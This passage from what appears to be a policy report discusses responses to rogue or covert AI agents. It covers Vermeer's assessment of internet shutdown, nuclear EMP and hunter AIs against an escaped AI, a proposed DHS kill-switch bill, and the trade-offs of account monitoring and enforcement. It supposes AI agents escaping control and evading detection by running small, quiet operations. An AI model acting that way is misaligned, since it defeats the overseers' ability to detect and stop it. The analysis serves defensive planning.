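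Participants also said that the United States lacked a plan for finding and shutting down affected systems. The exercises are useful evidence of what officials would want to know, but not of what would work. About two-thirds of the roughly 50 participants were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread widely. In the real attack on Hugging Face in July, a week passed between the company shutting out its attackers and learning who had been running them.

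If a dangerous AI spread worldwide before anyone stopped it, the remaining options would be poor. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might attempt quickly and alone.

Shutting down the internet would require control over many companies, a large share of them abroad. The network has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private connections. American organisations run most of the central servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. But stored copies of those addresses would keep many names working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the names. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, while depriving people of the network they would use to coordinate the AI's removal.

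The second option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Ordinary buildings might still protect many computers, and other nuclear powers could mistake the operation for a first strike. The third option, releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue one, is speculative and could create another system that nobody controls.

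Vermeer concludes that none of these options is reliable and that prevention and advance planning matter more. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, but thinks targeted options would probably be better where defenders can identify specific targets. Early detection is therefore valuable partly because it keeps targeted responses available.

In July 2026, American lawmakers introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". The lawmakers cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Such an order could work when a company is running the system, as OpenAI was in July, but an escaped agent has no operator to carry it out.

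### Objections to wider monitoring

Any system that searches a million accounts for 100 covert ones mostly examines innocent people. Some of them, such as journalists and dissidents, have good reasons to avoid identification, and a government could use records collected for AI safety against them.

A covert agent could run on 16 chips or fewer, so checks limited to large customers would miss it if the threshold were high enough to spare most small businesses. Voluntary identification is more promising. If 950,000 of the million accounts belonged to users who had verified their identity, and none of those accounts was covert, defenders could concentrate on the other 50,000. The test described earlier would then flag about 500 lawful accounts instead of 9,999, and 17% of its flags would be correct instead of 1%. Some of the 50,000 accounts would still belong to people who valued their privacy,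 so a person should review each flag before anyone loses an account.

Critics also point out that operators can move to countries with weaker rules. Proxy networks have already done so, and a cloud company that checks its customers may lose some to a foreign competitor that does not. Defenders can reply that a partial barrier still hinders operators, especially while relatively few companies run the best models. That argument weakens as more countries build large data centres, and it does not hold when a state protects the operators.

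Models that actors run themselves are a more lasting problem. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Providers are therefore likely to see a new capability in use before people can run it privately, which gives defenders some time to fix weaknesses. After that, defenders have to rely more on platforms, victims and whoever supplied the chips. Lists of people who download open-weight models would not help much, because there are far too many downloads to treat each one as suspicious. Bollinger and colleagues cite a study that counted 43.1 million downloads of models modified to remove their safeguards.

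Finally, stronger enforcement may lead covert actors to keep their operations small and quiet. In the hazard model, doubling enforcement pressure cut the best size for an operation by about 30%. The smaller operation faces exactly the same hazard rate as the larger one did before the increase. Defenders would catch the same share of operations each year and might think they had achieved nothing, although each operation would produce about 30% less.

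This is a gain only if the number of operations stays about the same. If two smaller operations replaced each large one, total output would rise by about 40%. The gain also depends on what the operation is for. A spam business that shrinks by 30% does less harm, but a small group that wants to steal one model or sabotage one power station may lose nothing by staying small.
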